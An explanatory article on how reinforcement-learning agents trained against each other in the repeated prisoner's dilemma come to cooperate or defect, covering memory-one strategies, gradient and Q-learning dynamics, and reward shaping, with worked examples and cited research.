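# Cooperation and its stability among AI agents trained against one another in repeated games

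## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means to learn it by gradient

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Economists and biologists use the repeated game as their basic model of cooperation between self-interested parties, such as firms setting prices in the same market or rival states deciding how much to spend on arms.

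Computer scientists study the repeated prisoner's dilemma because programs can learn to play it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different behaviours and shifts towards those that earn more reward. When two such agents learn against each other, nobody picks the strategies they end up with. Training can lead to lasting cooperation or to mutual defection, and researchers have worked for several decades to find out which conditions favour each result. The game is small enough that they can calculate much of this exactly.

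### The game and its payoffs

Most of the exact work uses a version called the donation game. As LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, set it out, a player who cooperates pays a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. Both move at the same time. The running example has b = 2 and c = 1, which gives these payoffs per round (agent 1's payoff first):

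| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) train their agents on this table in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use −1, −3, 0 and −2 in place of 1, −1, 2 and 0, so each payoff is 2 lower. This difference doesn't change how strategies compare, but in their results an average of −1 per round means full cooperation and −2 means full defection.

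Cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. A player's average payoff over many rounds therefore depends only on how often each side cooperated. If agent 1 cooperates in a fraction x₁ of rounds and agent 2 in a fraction x₂, agent 1 averages 2x₂ − x₁.

In a single round, defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whichever move the other player makes. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone.

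### The chance of another round

Repetition does not help if both players know which round is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard argument, backward induction. In the last round, there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the round before can change it, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. It also applies if both players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds.

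Theorists avoid this problem by leaving the length open. After every round the game continues with probability γ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − γ). The mathematics is much the same if γ is instead a discount factor, which makes a payoff in the next round worth γ times a payoff now. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, or 25 rounds on average. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, set it to 0.999, or about 1,000 rounds.

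Suppose agent 2 plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying agent 1's previous move. If agent 1 cooperates, it loses 1 immediately, but agent 2 will cooperate in the next round. That is worth 2 if the next round happens, or 2γ in expectation. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when 2γ is at least 1, and in general when γ is at least c/b. The same comparison holds in every round, so at or above this threshold agent 1 can do no better than always cooperating. At γ = 0.96, steady cooperation earns 25 in expectation, while steady defection earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.4, cooperation earns about 1.67 in expectation, less than the 2 from defection.

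Two tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other in every round. When γ ≥ c/b, neither can do better by switching strategies, so they form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is weak, because an agent that cooperated unconditionally would earn just as much against tit-for-tat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit-for-tat is also in general not subgame perfect, which means that after some histories a player would do better to abandon it. If one of two tit-for-tat players defected once, the other would gain by overlooking it, because retaliation sets off a string of alternating defections.

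### Strategies as short lists of probabilities

A strategy can depend on the whole history of play, which makes the set of possible strategies unmanageably large. Researchers therefore often restrict agents to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Such a strategy is specified by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected. The entries follow Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, with the usual cooperative opening added for every strategy except always-defect.

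| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 − c/b | 1 | 1 − c/b |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With b = 2 and c = 1, generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1/2 after its opponent defects. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects and then defects for good. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 1 or 2 and switches after −1 or 0, so it returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection. It differs from grim trigger only in its move after mutual defection.

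The first four strategies ignore the player's own last move. Such strategies are called reactive and are described by two numbers: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance after the other defected. Always-defect is (0, 0), always-cooperate is (1, 1), tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat in the running example is (1, ½). The difference r = p − q, called the degree of reciprocity, measures how strongly a player's behaviour depends on the other's. It is 0 for both unconditional strategies and 1 for tit-for-tat.

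Generosity matters once players make mistakes. Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move 1% of the time. A slip between two tit-for-tat players starts retaliation that only another slip can end, and in the long run they cooperate in half of all rounds, for an average of 0.5. Two generous tit-for-tat players with the same error rate average about 0.98.

### The long-run payoff of one pair

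For two reactive players the long-run payoff takes a few lines of arithmetic. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, start from the observation that agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with a probability r₂ higher after a cooperation. Its long-run rate of cooperation is therefore x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, and likewise x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂. Solving the two equations gives

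x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂).

For example, if agent 1 is at (0.6, 0.35) and agent 2 is at (1, 0.2), then agent 1 is only mildly responsive, with r₁ = 0.25, and agent 2 is close to tit-for-tat, with r₂ = 0.8. The formula gives x₁ = (0.35 + 0.05)/0.8 = 0.5, and then x₂ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The less responsive agent 1 does better, averaging 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 per round, while agent 2 averages 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4.

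The formula breaks down when r₁r₂ = 1, as with two error-free tit-for-tat players, because their opening moves then affect play forever and no single long-run average exists. Wolfe and Plotkin avoid this by keeping both probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, which amounts to assuming a small error rate.

Full memory-one strategies need a little more bookkeeping. From each of the four outcomes, the two players' probabilities determine the chance of each outcome in the following round. If both cooperated, for instance, the chance that both cooperate again is the product of their two "after CC" entries. These sixteen chances form a table M, and the opening moves give a starting distribution ν₀ over the four outcomes. As McAvoy and colleagues write it, the average discounted payoff is

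(1 − γ) · ν₀ · (I − γM)⁻¹ · (1, −1, 2, 0),

where I is the identity matrix and the last bracket lists agent 1's payoffs after CC, CD, DC and DD. The practical value of the formula is that it is a smooth function of all ten probabilities. Given both policies, one can calculate how much a tiny change in any entry would raise or lower either player's payoff.

### The gradient step

A policy, in reinforcement learning, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, usually with adjustable numbers in it. Here those numbers are the two or five probabilities. In a neural network they are the connection weights. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast the agent's payoff rises as that number increases. A gradient step moves every number a short distance in proportion to its slope:

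new policy = old policy + η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Foerster and colleagues call an agent that does this while treating the other player as fixed a naive learner.

In the gradient that Wolfe and Plotkin derive for reactive strategies, agent 1's payoff rises with p₁ at the rate (br₂ − c)x₂/(1 − r₁r₂) and with q₁ at the rate (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂). The shared factor br₂ − c is the net return on a little extra cooperation, which lowers agent 1's payoff by c and raises it by br₂ through agent 2's response. The factors x₂ and 1 − x₂ reflect how often agent 1 uses each probability, since p₁ applies only after agent 2 cooperates and q₁ only after it defects.

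In the example above, an extra unit of cooperation by agent 1 takes 1 from its payoff and returns 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The slope of agent 1's payoff is 0.45 in p₁ and 0.30 in q₁, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves (p₁, q₁) from (0.6, 0.35) to (0.645, 0.38). If agent 2's strategy stayed the same, this step would raise agent 1's payoff from 0.70 to about 0.73.

Agent 2 is learning too. Agent 1 barely responds to what agent 2 does, so agent 2 loses 1 for each extra unit of cooperation and gets back only 0.5. Both of agent 2's slopes are about −0.31, and a step at the same learning rate moves it from (1, 0.2) to roughly (0.97, 0.17). After both steps, agent 1 earns about 0.66, less than it started with, even though its own step followed its payoff gradient upward. Agent 2's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.48.

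Meulemans and colleagues describe this difficulty as non-stationarity. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it changes whenever they update. Those updates depend partly on the agent's own behaviour, because the others learn from it. A naive learner's gradient accounts for the effect of agent 1's policy on agent 2's next moves, but not on agent 2's next policy.

### Estimating the slope from play

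Computing an exact gradient requires knowing both policies and having a formula for the payoff. Agents usually have neither, so they estimate the gradient from games they have played. Foerster and colleagues use the standard method, the policy gradient. The two agents play a large batch of games with their policies fixed, and both update before the next batch. To update, each agent takes every move it made, adds up the discounted payoffs that followed, and subtracts a baseline, which is a prediction of what that situation normally yields. It then makes moves whose total exceeds the baseline more likely and the rest less likely.

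Each move's contribution is weighted by the slope of the logarithm of its probability. This slope is 1/0.6 for a move made with probability 0.6 and 1/0.1 for a move made with probability 0.1. Rare moves appear less often in the sample, so each must count for more to make the average correct. Averaged over infinitely many games of the same length, the estimate equals the exact gradient of the expected payoff. Over a finite batch it varies around that value, and the baseline is meant to reduce this variation. Foerster and colleagues use batches of 4,000 games.

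The method needs no formula for the payoff, so it also works unchanged for neural networks playing far more complicated games. Its limitation for cooperation is that an agent learns only about situations that come up in play. If the other player never defects, the batch contains no information about how best to respond to a defection.

### Many equilibria and no rule for choosing among them

The folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game. The game must be able to produce those payoffs, and each player must get more than it could guarantee for itself. In the running example, a player can always guarantee itself 0 by defecting, so the equilibrium outcomes include both players earning 1, both earning 0.3, and one earning nearly 1.5 while the other earns barely more than 0.

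In the proof, the players follow a fixed pattern of moves that yields the desired average payoffs, under the threat that if either departs from it, the other will defect forever. For a patient player, the lasting loss outweighs any gain from departing once. Mutual defection is an equilibrium even without a threat.

Restricting players to memory-one strategies does not narrow the set of equilibria much. McAvoy and colleagues list four types of symmetric equilibrium among these strategies. The players may both cooperate, both defect, take turns cooperating, or use equalizers, strategies that fix the other player's payoff whatever it does. Generous tit-for-tat is an equalizer. In the running example, every reactive strategy averages exactly 1 against (1, ½), because each extra unit of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises it by 2 × ½ = 1 through the opponent's response.

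The folk theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but not which equilibrium they will reach. Meulemans and colleagues call this the equilibrium selection problem and stress that equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, so convergence to one is not in itself a success. Wolfe and Plotkin similarly point out that the size of the set of equilibria makes cooperation possible but also leaves the outcome undetermined. Finding out where learners end up requires following the learning process from a given starting point under a given update rule.

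### Three meanings of stability

Authors who call a cooperative strategy "stable" may mean any of three properties, and a strategy can have one without the others.

Nash equilibrium is the most familiar notion of stability, in which no player gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. It describes a pair of finished strategies but doesn't describe how the players reached them or what they would do after a disturbance.

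A strategy resists invasion if, when everyone in a population plays it, a few newcomers with another strategy don't earn enough to spread. Baek and colleagues call a strategy robust if no single newcomer has a better chance of taking over the population than it would by luck, which is 1 in 100 for a population of 100. Always-defect fails this test even though it is a Nash equilibrium. In their calculation, a lone tit-for-tat player in a population of that size takes over with probability 0.013. Tit-for-tat fails as well. When players make occasional errors, always-cooperate displaces it, and always-defect then displaces always-cooperate.

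Win-stay, lose-shift does pass when c is small enough relative to b, but b = 2 and c = 1 are exactly at the limit. A constant defector earns 2 and 0 against it in alternate rounds, an average of 1, which is the same as win-stay, lose-shift players earn against each other.

Policies are stable under learning if, after a small push away from them, the agents' own updates bring the agents back. This kind of stability bears most directly on trained agents. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, contrast it with resistance to invaders, which compares the overall payoffs of whole strategies. In their analysis of agents that learn the value of each action, policies are stable if the prescribed move is strictly the best one in every situation the agent can observe. Tit-for-tat does not meet this condition because a patient agent's best reply to it is to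 cooperate after every outcome, including those after which tit-for-tat would defect. The agent's updates therefore lead it away from tit-for-tat and towards always-cooperate.

Always-defect and generous tit-for-tat show that a strategy can have some of the three properties and lack others. Two gradient learners close to always-defect hardly respond to each other, so neither gains by cooperating more, and their updates push them back towards defection. Always-defect is therefore stable under learning, although a tit-for-tat newcomer can invade it. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, generous tit-for-tat withstands invasion by less cooperative strategies, and since it makes every reply equally good, the gradient there is zero and learners who reach it stay there. But they also prove that if a whole population of equally fast learners at that point becomes slightly more forgiving, it never returns.

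### Trained and chosen policies

Much of what people know about good play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from strategies that somebody chose. Entrants in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980 wrote complete programs, so they could submit a finished strategy such as tit-for-tat. McAvoy and colleagues observe that researchers know a lot about which strategies sustain cooperation but much less about how players could learn them, especially when both are learning at once.

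A designer can choose tit-for-tat directly, without asking whether a half-finished version of it would do well. A gradient learner has to start from some initial policy, often a random one, and each update follows the estimated direction of higher reward against the other agent's current policy. If reaching a good strategy requires passing through policies that do worse, the learner will normally not reach it, however good it is. The policy it ends up with depends on the starting point, the learning rates and how the other agent's policy changes during training.

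A trained policy also differs from a chosen strategy in that its responses need not all be deliberate. Tit-for-tat answers a defection with a defection because its author wanted defections punished. LaPorte and colleagues show that once everyone in a population is certain to cooperate after mutual cooperation, the slopes for the other three responses fall to zero, because those responses no longer affect anyone's payoff. Two trained agents can therefore cooperate in every round while their responses to a defection are left over from earlier training.

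## Why two gradient learners usually end in mutual defection

Two agents that each follow their own payoff gradient in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting against each other. For reactive strategies, one line of algebra explains most of it. Substituting agent 2's rate of cooperation, x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, into agent 1's average payoff, bx₂ − cx₁, gives

payoff of agent 1 = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

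Both of agent 1's slopes share the factor br₂ − c. Agent 1 controls only x₁, so it gains from cooperating more only when r₂, agent 2's degree of reciprocity, is above c/b. This threshold recurs throughout Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis.

Agent 1's incentive to cooperate depends on agent 2's reciprocity, not on how often agent 2 cooperates. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation is worthwhile only if reciprocity exceeds 1/2. An opponent at (0.9, 0.6) cooperates in at least 60% of rounds, but its reciprocity is only 0.3, so a learner facing it drifts towards defection. An opponent at (0.6, 0) cooperates in at most 60% of rounds, but its reciprocity of 0.6 makes cooperation worthwhile.

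The same minimum reciprocity, c/b, applies to cooperative equilibria. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), the reactive strategies that sustain full cooperation are those with p = 1 and q no higher than 1 − c/b, so their reciprocity is at least c/b.

If the game continues with probability γ, the delay in agent 2's response raises the threshold to c/(γb). In the running example, the threshold is 0.52 at γ = 0.96 and 0.83 at γ = 0.6.

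### How rarely a random opponent rewards cooperation

Suppose an opponent's p and q are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The strategies with p − q above 1/2 form a triangle in the corner of the unit square next to tit-for-tat. Its two short sides have length 1/2, so its area is 1/8. The other seven out of eight random opponents push a gradient learner towards defection. In a random pair, both agents are above the threshold with probability 1/64, and both are below it with probability 49/64, or 77%.

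The share of random opponents above the threshold is (1 − c/b)²/2, which rises as c/b falls and is about 40% when c/b is 0.1. It can never exceed half, because half of all random strategies cooperate less after cooperation than after defection.

### How one agent's lost reciprocity undoes the other's cooperation

A pair with one agent above the threshold can start by cooperating and still end in mutual defection. In the table below, agent 1 begins as a nearly unconditional cooperator and agent 2 as a fairly strict reciprocator. Both follow exact gradients with a learning rate of 0.1, and any probability that would fall below 0 is set to 0.

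| Steps taken | Agent 1 (p, q) | r₁ | Agent 2 (p, q) | r₂ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.80) | 0.10 | (0.90, 0.30) | 0.60 | 0.78, 0.94 |
| 1 | (0.92, 0.80) | 0.11 | (0.82, 0.29) | 0.53 | 0.64, 1.02 |
| 2 | (0.92, 0.81) | 0.12 | (0.75, 0.28) | 0.47 | 0.51, 1.08 |
| 5 | (0.89, 0.78) | 0.11 | (0.54, 0.25) | 0.29 | 0.15, 1.18 |
| 10 | (0.78, 0.58) | 0.20 | (0.24, 0.16) | 0.08 | −0.19, 1.03 |
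| 18 | (0.69, 0) | 0.69 | (0.15, 0.11) | 0.04 | 0.15, 0.04 |
| 38 | (0.26, 0) | 0.26 | (0.16, 0) | 0.16 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 hardly responds to what agent 2 does, so agent 2 gains by cooperating less. Because agent 1 nearly always cooperates, agent 2 mostly uses p₂, and p₂ falls much faster than q₂. Agent 2 therefore reciprocates less. Agent 1 cooperates slightly more with each step at first. After two steps, r₂ is below 1/2 and agent 1 starts to cooperate less.

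Subtracting one slope from the other shows that r₁ changes in proportion to (br₂ − c)(2x₂ − 1), which helps explain the later rows. By step 5 agent 2 defects in more than half of all rounds, so agent 1 lowers q₁ faster than p₁, and r₁ rises. It passes 1/2 after 15 steps, and agent 2 then starts to cooperate more. But agent 1 now mostly defects, so agent 2's increase goes almost entirely into q₂, which lowers r₂ further and gives agent 1 no reason to respond. Agent 1 keeps lowering p₁, the brief recovery ends, and after 38 steps neither agent cooperates.

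Other models contain the same mechanism. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), one player punishes less in order to keep cooperation going, the other defects more, and each change reinforces the other. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) examines a game in which players can simulate each other before they move. Naive learners that started close to conditional cooperation drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which weakened the incentive to reward cooperation.

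### Which starting points escape

Wolfe and Plotkin derive the gradient for two learners with the same strategy and the same learning rate. In this gradient, p changes in proportion to q(r − c/b) and q changes in proportion to (1 − p)(r − c/b). This direction is at right angles to the line from the current strategy to tit-for-tat at (1, 0), so the pair moves along a circle centred on tit-for-tat. Cooperation increases if r is above c/b and decreases if r is below it.

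In the running example, any pair that starts more than 1/2 away from tit-for-tat ends in mutual defection. These starting points cover about 80% of the square and include always-cooperate, which is a full unit away. About 11% of starting points lead to full cooperation. The rest lead to strategies with a reciprocity of exactly 1/2, where the gradient is zero and the agents cooperate in fewer than half of all rounds. Cooperation is much more likely at c/b = 0.1, where 36% of starting points lead to defection, 36% to full cooperation and 27% to partial cooperation.

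Outcomes are harder to map when the two agents have different strategies. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* covers payoffs outside the donation game and finds that the set of starting strategies leading to cooperation almost disappears when the payoff for mutual cooperation is no higher than the average of the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. The set grows as the payoff for mutual cooperation rises. For some payoffs, small differences in the starting strategies change the final outcome, especially near the edge of defection's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends in defection.

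Patience does little to help a pair cooperate. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.96 to 1 increases the share of random opponents above the threshold only from 11.5% to 12.5%. Patience can matter much more under replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) proves that, as strategies grow longer and the discount factor approaches its limit, the chance of starting in the basin of pure defection falls to zero. Wolfe and Plotkin's pairs still converged to mutual defection with random noise in their updates.

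### Learners with all four probabilities

When agents can also respond to their own last move, no single threshold determines whether cooperation is beneficial. For example, an agent playing win-stay, lose-shift rewards its opponent for cooperating in a round where both cooperated, but punishes its opponent for cooperating in a round where the agent itself defected. A learner can therefore gain by becoming more likely to cooperate after some outcomes and less likely after others.

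LaPorte and colleagues mapped these gradients for two identical players on a grid of 6,561 strategies, with c/b = 0.1. All four slopes were positive at 1,424 strategies and negative at 3,269. Nearly all the others had mixed signs. When they followed the gradient from each strategy, 28% of paths reached full cooperation, 21% reached full defection, and 6% ended at equalizers. The remaining 45% stopped at some other edge of the strategy space. The calculation ended as soon as any probability reached 0 or 1, so the final outcome of those paths is unknown.

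These results are more favourable than the running example's because cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff so little. LaPorte and colleagues also find that cooperation can withstand small changes in strategy under looser conditions than a Nash equilibrium requires. A gradient learner compares its policy only with nearby ones, so it can remain at a cooperative policy even if a very different policy would give it a higher payoff.

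Pairs that start with different random strategies do worse. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) trained fixed pairs in games averaging 10,000 rounds. Most pairs ended near the mutual-defection payoff, though a few reached full cooperation.

### What naive learners do in experiments

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners that adjusted all five memory-one probabilities, with a discount factor of 0.96. Over 50 runs, the agents averaged −1.98 per round, where mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation gives −1. That is 0.02 out of a possible 1 on the running example's scale. The agents used exact gradients, so estimation error can't explain the result.

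The average was −1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.14. One fully cooperative run and 49 fully defecting ones would produce both figures, though other mixtures could too. Agents that estimated their gradients from play also averaged −1.98.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) tried to encourage cooperation by starting every game as if both memory-one agents had just cooperated. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round. They varied the temptation payoff, which a player earns by defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation emerged reliably only when this payoff was so low that cooperating was the better move even in a single round.

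However, their payoffs were harsher than the donation game's. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1, and a player who cooperated with a defector lost 1.5 times the temptation payoff. With the running example's temptation payoff of 2, that loss is 3 instead of 1, so a player who has only partly learned to cooperate loses more when the other defects.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also explain why evolutionary models often predict more cooperation. In a population of defectors, a rare tit-for-tat player loses a little to each defector but gains a great deal whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player. Two learners training only against each other never meet a third player, so if one moves towards tit-for-tat while the other still defects, it just earns less.

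More recent experiments show the same pattern, with somewhat more exceptions. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026), ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of cases in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round, it reached cooperation from only 27% of starting points.

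In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues extended the study of independent learners to games in which cooperating or defecting takes many steps, using neural networks as policies. Foerster and colleagues tested naive learners in one such game, the Coin Game. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can reach, each scores 0 on average. The naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, which amounts to defection in this game.

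### What convergence theory guarantees

A proof that learners converge to a Nash equilibrium is also a proof that they end in defection when mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (2013, first presented in 2000), Singh, Kearns and Mansour studied two players with two actions each. Each player's strategy is a single probability of choosing one of the actions, so players can't respond to earlier moves. They proved that under gradient ascent with very small steps, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or they keep circling while the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium.

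In the donation game, the slope of each player's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −c, whatever the other player does. Both probabilities therefore fall steadily to 0. Learners without memory thus converge to the only Nash equilibrium available to them, which is mutual defection.

Giving the agents memory creates cooperative equilibria, and the proof no longer applies. Later results, which Shcherbinin and colleagues review, guarantee that policy gradient converges if it starts close enough to a suitably stable equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't cover starting points farther away, so the equilibrium selection problem remains.

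Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proved that no broader convergence guarantee can cover all games. He calls a learning rule reasonable if it comes to rest only where every player's gradient is zero and avoids points from which all the players could improve by moving in any direction. He constructed a smooth two-player game whose only zero-gradient point is one that a reasonable rule must avoid. In this game, every reasonable rule either keeps moving forever within a bounded region or diverges to infinitely bad outcomes for both players.

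Adding a good resting point to a game doesn't ensure that learners will reach it. Letcher showed that the point's basin of attraction can be so small that a learner with a random start misses it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. He constructed games specifically for this proof and left open whether such behaviour occurs in the larger games that researchers train agents on. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners mostly do settle down, but usually into mutual defection, because its basin of attraction is so large.

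### Changing what the agents want

One way to shrink that basin is to change the reward. Suppose agent 1 maximises its own payoff plus w times agent 2's payoff. The sum is

(bx₂ − cx₁) + w(bx₁ − cx₂) = (b − wc)x₂ − (c − wb)x₁.

This has the same form as the original payoff, with b − wc in place of the benefit and c − wb in place of the cost. As long as b − wc is positive, the threshold on agent 2's reciprocity therefore falls from c/b to (c − wb)/(b − wc). For b = 2 and c = 1, it changes as follows:

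| Weight w on the partner's payoff | Effective cost | Effective benefit | Threshold | Random opponents above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.42 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% |

When w is greater than c/b, which is 1/2 here, agent 1 prefers to cooperate even if its opponent ignores its behaviour, so the dilemma disappears. With a smaller weight the dilemma remains, but agent 1 needs less reciprocity from its opponent to prefer cooperating.

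Several training methods use versions of this idea. Wolfe and Plotkin cite a 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues that adds the group's average payoff to each agent's objective. In a two-player game, putting weight v on the group average and 1 − v on one's own payoff is equivalent to setting w = v/(2 − v), so v must exceed 2/3 to remove the dilemma in the running example.

Lerer and Peysakhovich set w to 1, training both agents on the sum of their rewards. They point out that this is equivalent to one controller playing both sides, so the usual convergence guarantees for a single learner apply again. In their version of the Coin Game, two agents trained this way averaged 68 points each, while two agents trained selfishly averaged 2 each. But the cooperative agents had no defence against a partner that didn't share their goal. When one was paired with a selfish agent, the selfish agent averaged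 109 points and the cooperative one −56.

Inequity aversion works differently because the weight depends on who is ahead. In the model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a person is less satisfied when earning more than others, and loses at least as much satisfaction when earning less. Suppose an agent subtracts β times its lead from its payoff when it is ahead and α times its deficit when it is behind. In the donation game, this is equivalent to a positive weight w = β/(1 − β) when the agent is ahead and a negative weight w = −α/(1 + α) when it is behind. With β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when the agent is ahead and 0.71 when it is behind.

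An inequity-averse agent is therefore more willing than a selfish one to return favours but less willing to offer them first. If β is greater than c/(b + c), which is 1/3 in the running example, two unconditional cooperators have no reason to defect, because their aversion to being ahead outweighs the gain. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since whoever cooperates first falls behind. A fixed weight above c/b on the other agent's payoff removes that equilibrium, whereas inequity aversion only adds a cooperative one.

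The main objection to both approaches is that they assume the goodwill they are supposed to explain. Foerster and colleagues similarly object that cooperation is "directly coded into the algorithm" in several earlier methods, including Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat for complex games. This may not matter to a developer who trains both agents and can choose any reward that works, but it matters more when the agents have different owners. Against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, an owner whose agent also cooperates earns 1 per round, while an owner who sets w to 0 and trains a defector earns 2. The owners' choice of rewards is then itself a prisoner's dilemma.

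## When agents that learn action values come to cooperate

Many reinforcement learners estimate each action's long-run value and usually take the action with the highest estimate, rather than following a payoff gradient. Like gradient learners, pairs of these agents often end up in mutual defection, but they can escape it in ways that gradient learners cannot. Whether they do depends on how much weight they give future payoffs, how much they explore, and how quickly new estimates change their behaviour.

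In 1996, Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites trained agents to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma by learning action values. According to *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), Sandholm and Crites looked only at how well the agents performed and did not vary the conditions of the game. Later studies vary the payoffs, the discount factor and the settings of the learning method.

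### How a value learner works

The most common method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. With one round of memory there are four situations (CC, CD, DC and DD) and two actions, so the table has eight entries. Each entry estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. In every round, the agent goes through four steps:

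1. With probability 1 − ε, it takes the action with the higher entry for the current situation. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random.
2. It observes its payoff r and the new situation s′.
3. It calculates a target, which is r plus γ times the higher of the two entries for s′.
4. It moves the entry it just used a fraction α of the way towards the target: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target.

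Suppose b = 2, c = 1, γ = 0.96 and α = 0.1. After mutual cooperation, an agent's entries are 20 for cooperating and 21 for defecting, so it defects. It earns 2, and its best entry in the new situation is 5. The target is 2 + 0.96 × 5 = 6.8, and the entry for defecting falls from 21 to 19.58. That is below 20, so the agent will cooperate after the next round of mutual cooperation.

A naive gradient learner changes its probability of cooperating in small steps. A Q-learner's strategy stays the same while its estimates drift, then switches completely when the estimate for one action overtakes the estimate for the other. This lets it jump between strategies without passing through the intermediate ones, where a payoff gradient might push it back. Its estimates may also be wrong, so it may cooperate for a while even when defecting would give it a higher payoff.

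SARSA differs from Q-learning only in the target. It uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random, instead of the higher entry. Expected SARSA accounts for the agent's future exploration by averaging the two entries, weighted by how often the agent would take each action. If the entries for the new situation are 5 and 3 and ε is 0.1, Q-learning uses 5 and expected SARSA uses 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.9.

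When a game has too many situations for a table, a neural network can estimate the action values. Training changes the network's weights by gradient steps that reduce the error in these estimates but don't directly raise the payoff. The gradients are only approximate, because the target that the estimates are compared with depends on the same weights, and the usual update ignores this.

### Where two value learners can settle

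An agent with one round of memory has 16 strategies, because it chooses one of two actions after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) explain in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that when both agents use the same strategy, learning can settle on only three of these: always-defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift.

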